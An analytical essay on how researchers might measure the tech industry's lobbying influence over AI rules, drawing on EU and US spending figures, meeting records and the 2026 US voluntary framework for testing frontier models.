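The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these totals from the Transparency Register. The 2025 total covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, 2025) and includes lobbying on everything from telecommunications to consumer law, so it doesn't measure how much companies spent on the AI Act or on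 its definitions.

A newer figure from the same two groups is about half as large because it covers fewer organisations. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) gives €73 million for large technology companies. That figure counts only companies and associations that declared at least €1 million a year, as *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (The Brussels Times, 2026) explains.

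In the US, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any Big Tech company.

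Even totals for the same companies sometimes conflict. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.17 million for that quarter, which would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia. Yet Stan also reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, which would be true only if OpenAI spent less than $250,000. The two counts probably differ in what they include, such as payments to outside lobbying firms. A researcher who took one quarter from each source could mistake the difference between the counts for a jump in spending.

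### Effort and access

Even accurate spending figures measure effort, not influence. Companies tend to spend more when a rule threatens them, so the biggest budgets may coincide with the strictest rules. Companies may also want opposite things. OpenAI and Anthropic set their $3.17 million record in the same quarter that they supported an executive order on testing AI models and other technology executives tried to stop it. A single total for the industry would hide that disagreement.

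Meeting records measure industry's access to officials. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that large technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, or about three per working day. AI was the most common topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. These figures show whom officials listened to, which is a fair reason for concern if hardly anyone else got a hearing, but they don't show whether officials did what the companies asked.

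A company whose views officials already share may not need to meet with them, while a rival may meet with them ten times and still not get the rules it wants. A researcher who ranked the two by number of meetings would wrongly rate the rival as more successful.

### Meetings and comments together

Some studies combine meetings with written comments. Logeart's study of Commission regulations supports the view that meetings matter, but Logeart took companies' requests from their comments, so the study can't detect requests they made only in meetings.

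Libgober's study of US rulemaking avoids this difficulty by using share prices. If a bank persuaded a regulator to soften a rule before the proposal came out, the bank's shares might rise when the regulator announced the proposal. Researchers still have to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies, since those that seek meetings may be the ones with the most to gain from the rule anyway.

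Suresh and colleagues used meetings to check whether their matches between lobby papers and MEPs' speeches were plausible. They found 1,365 pairs of an MEP and an organisation that had met, involving 125 MEPs, and also collected pairs that had shared each other's posts on Twitter. Their best method would rank a linked pair above an unlinked one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speeches date from 2014 to 2019 and the meetings took place afterwards, so the meetings can't have caused the speeches. The study also omits individual companies, on the grounds that associations mostly represent them and companies rarely publish position papers. A study of AI thresholds that did the same would exclude OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

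A study of AI definitions could sort requests by whether a company made them in a letter, in a meeting or in both, and compare how often each kind succeeded. If officials granted 30% of the requests companies raised in meetings and 10% of those they made only in letters, meetings might have tripled the chance of success. But companies might save meetings for requests they expect to win, and the researcher would need the meeting minutes to check.

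### The voluntary testing framework

The Trump administration's 2026 framework for testing top models before release shows how little a researcher can learn when there is no consultation. Trump planned on 21 May to sign an executive order creating the framework. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House had shared a draft with companies two days earlier, and that developers would have had to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing a few hours beforehand.

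Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the AI executive order, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the vetting system. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Both accounts can be true, since the three men may have given him that argument or reinforced a view he already held.

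Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. Politico had published the unsigned May draft, so researchers can, unusually, compare the text before and after lobbying that left no written submissions. The access period is shorter in the signed order, which is consistent with influence by the callers, though it is not known whether any of them asked for 30 days. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the May draft already disclaimed mandatory authority, so the calls don't explain that provision.

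The framework applies to "covered frontier models". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would qualify. The order also told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", so companies' access was official policy. Given that access, companies probably influenced how the framework works, but it doesn't show whether they influenced the NSA's threshold.

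*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met in Washington on 4 August to review the current draft of the framework, which the public couldn't see. The framework applied to models whose developers don't release their code, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026), but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reported the next day that officials might extend it to open models. Developers of open models had an obvious reason to want their models excluded. Officials may also have seen little point in early access to models that anyone could soon download.

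Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text in August and sued in September. On 30 October the government told it that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had struck an agreement in September. The government's index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes, still gives some useful dates:

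- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" is dated 31 July. If that was the final text, nothing the companies said on 4 August can have changed it, although they may have seen earlier drafts.
- A draft executive order on AI security is dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. It could show whether officials had already shortened the access period by then.
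- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld them partly because they draw on the companies' confidential customer lists.

Even if Protect Democracy won, it might not learn who set the scope. It had narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the trusted partners, and the terms for joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse. Those categories don't include earlier drafts of the framework or companies' comments on them. The threshold may also be in the classified benchmarking documents rather than the seven-page text.

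Journalists learned much more about another agreement that autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments. According to the reports collected by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg conceived and circulated the accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Five people familiar with the meeting at which executives agreed the accord confirmed the account to Politico, and two of them said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials had also helped shape the text. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's chief executive wrote a government-backed text, and it came from people who were willing to talk. Nobody could have learned about the dinner from the $5.9 million Meta spent on lobbying that quarter.

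### Rules that officials never propose

If a company stops a rule before officials publish it, researchers have no text to compare. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a possible case, a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models. Officials had circulated the draft only internally, and researchers might never have known about it if two people hadn't told reporters.

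A missing rule is not always the result of industry influence. Most governments have no compute threshold, and many have probably never considered one. To attribute a missing rule to industry, a researcher needs evidence that officials intended to act, such as a public promise, an entry in a work plan or a leaked draft. She also needs evidence that they changed their minds because of a company rather than an election, a lack of staff or a legal problem. If officials never draft a proposal because they expect companies to defeat it, there may be no call or meeting to find, so she will still miss some cases.

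She also has to wait long enough before coding a rule's outcome. Anyone who coded the May order a few days after Trump postponed it would have recorded it as blocked, but by 2 June it was a delayed rule with a shorter access period.

### The records that would settle most disputes

Governments could make most of this guesswork unnecessary by keeping a log of changes to each definition and publishing it when they adopt the rule. For a fictional threshold, it might look like this:

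| Date | Change | Who had asked | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Threshold raised from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Two companies and a university, in letters | The draft covered small research models |
| 9 May | Compute spent on synthetic data no longer counts | One company, in a meeting on 6 May | Developers can't measure it reliably |

The log would need four kinds of record behind it:

1. **Dated drafts.** These would show when officials made each change, such as the EU's tenfold cut in late 2023.
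2. **Submissions in full.** These would show how many respondents had asked for the threshold that officials adopted, and why.
3. **Meeting notes linked to clauses.** A list saying that a company met a legislator "to discuss AI" is of little use. A note saying that it asked for a revenue test of $500 million could explain the change California made in September 2025.
4. **A reason for each change to a threshold.** Even a short one, like the Commission's footnote on 10^23, gives outsiders something to check.

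Officials can reasonably object to publishing all this while they are still drafting, because they may stop writing down their doubts if companies and campaigners can read them immediately. The US government argued something similar when it withheld the framework partly to protect its internal deliberations. Waiting until officials have adopted the rule would address some of this concern, and companies could ask officials to redact trade secrets such as the size of an unreleased model.

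An official could still leave a dinner conversation out of the log or record a false reason. But if the threshold changed between two dated drafts with no discussion of it in letters or meeting notes, researchers would at least know which week to ask about.
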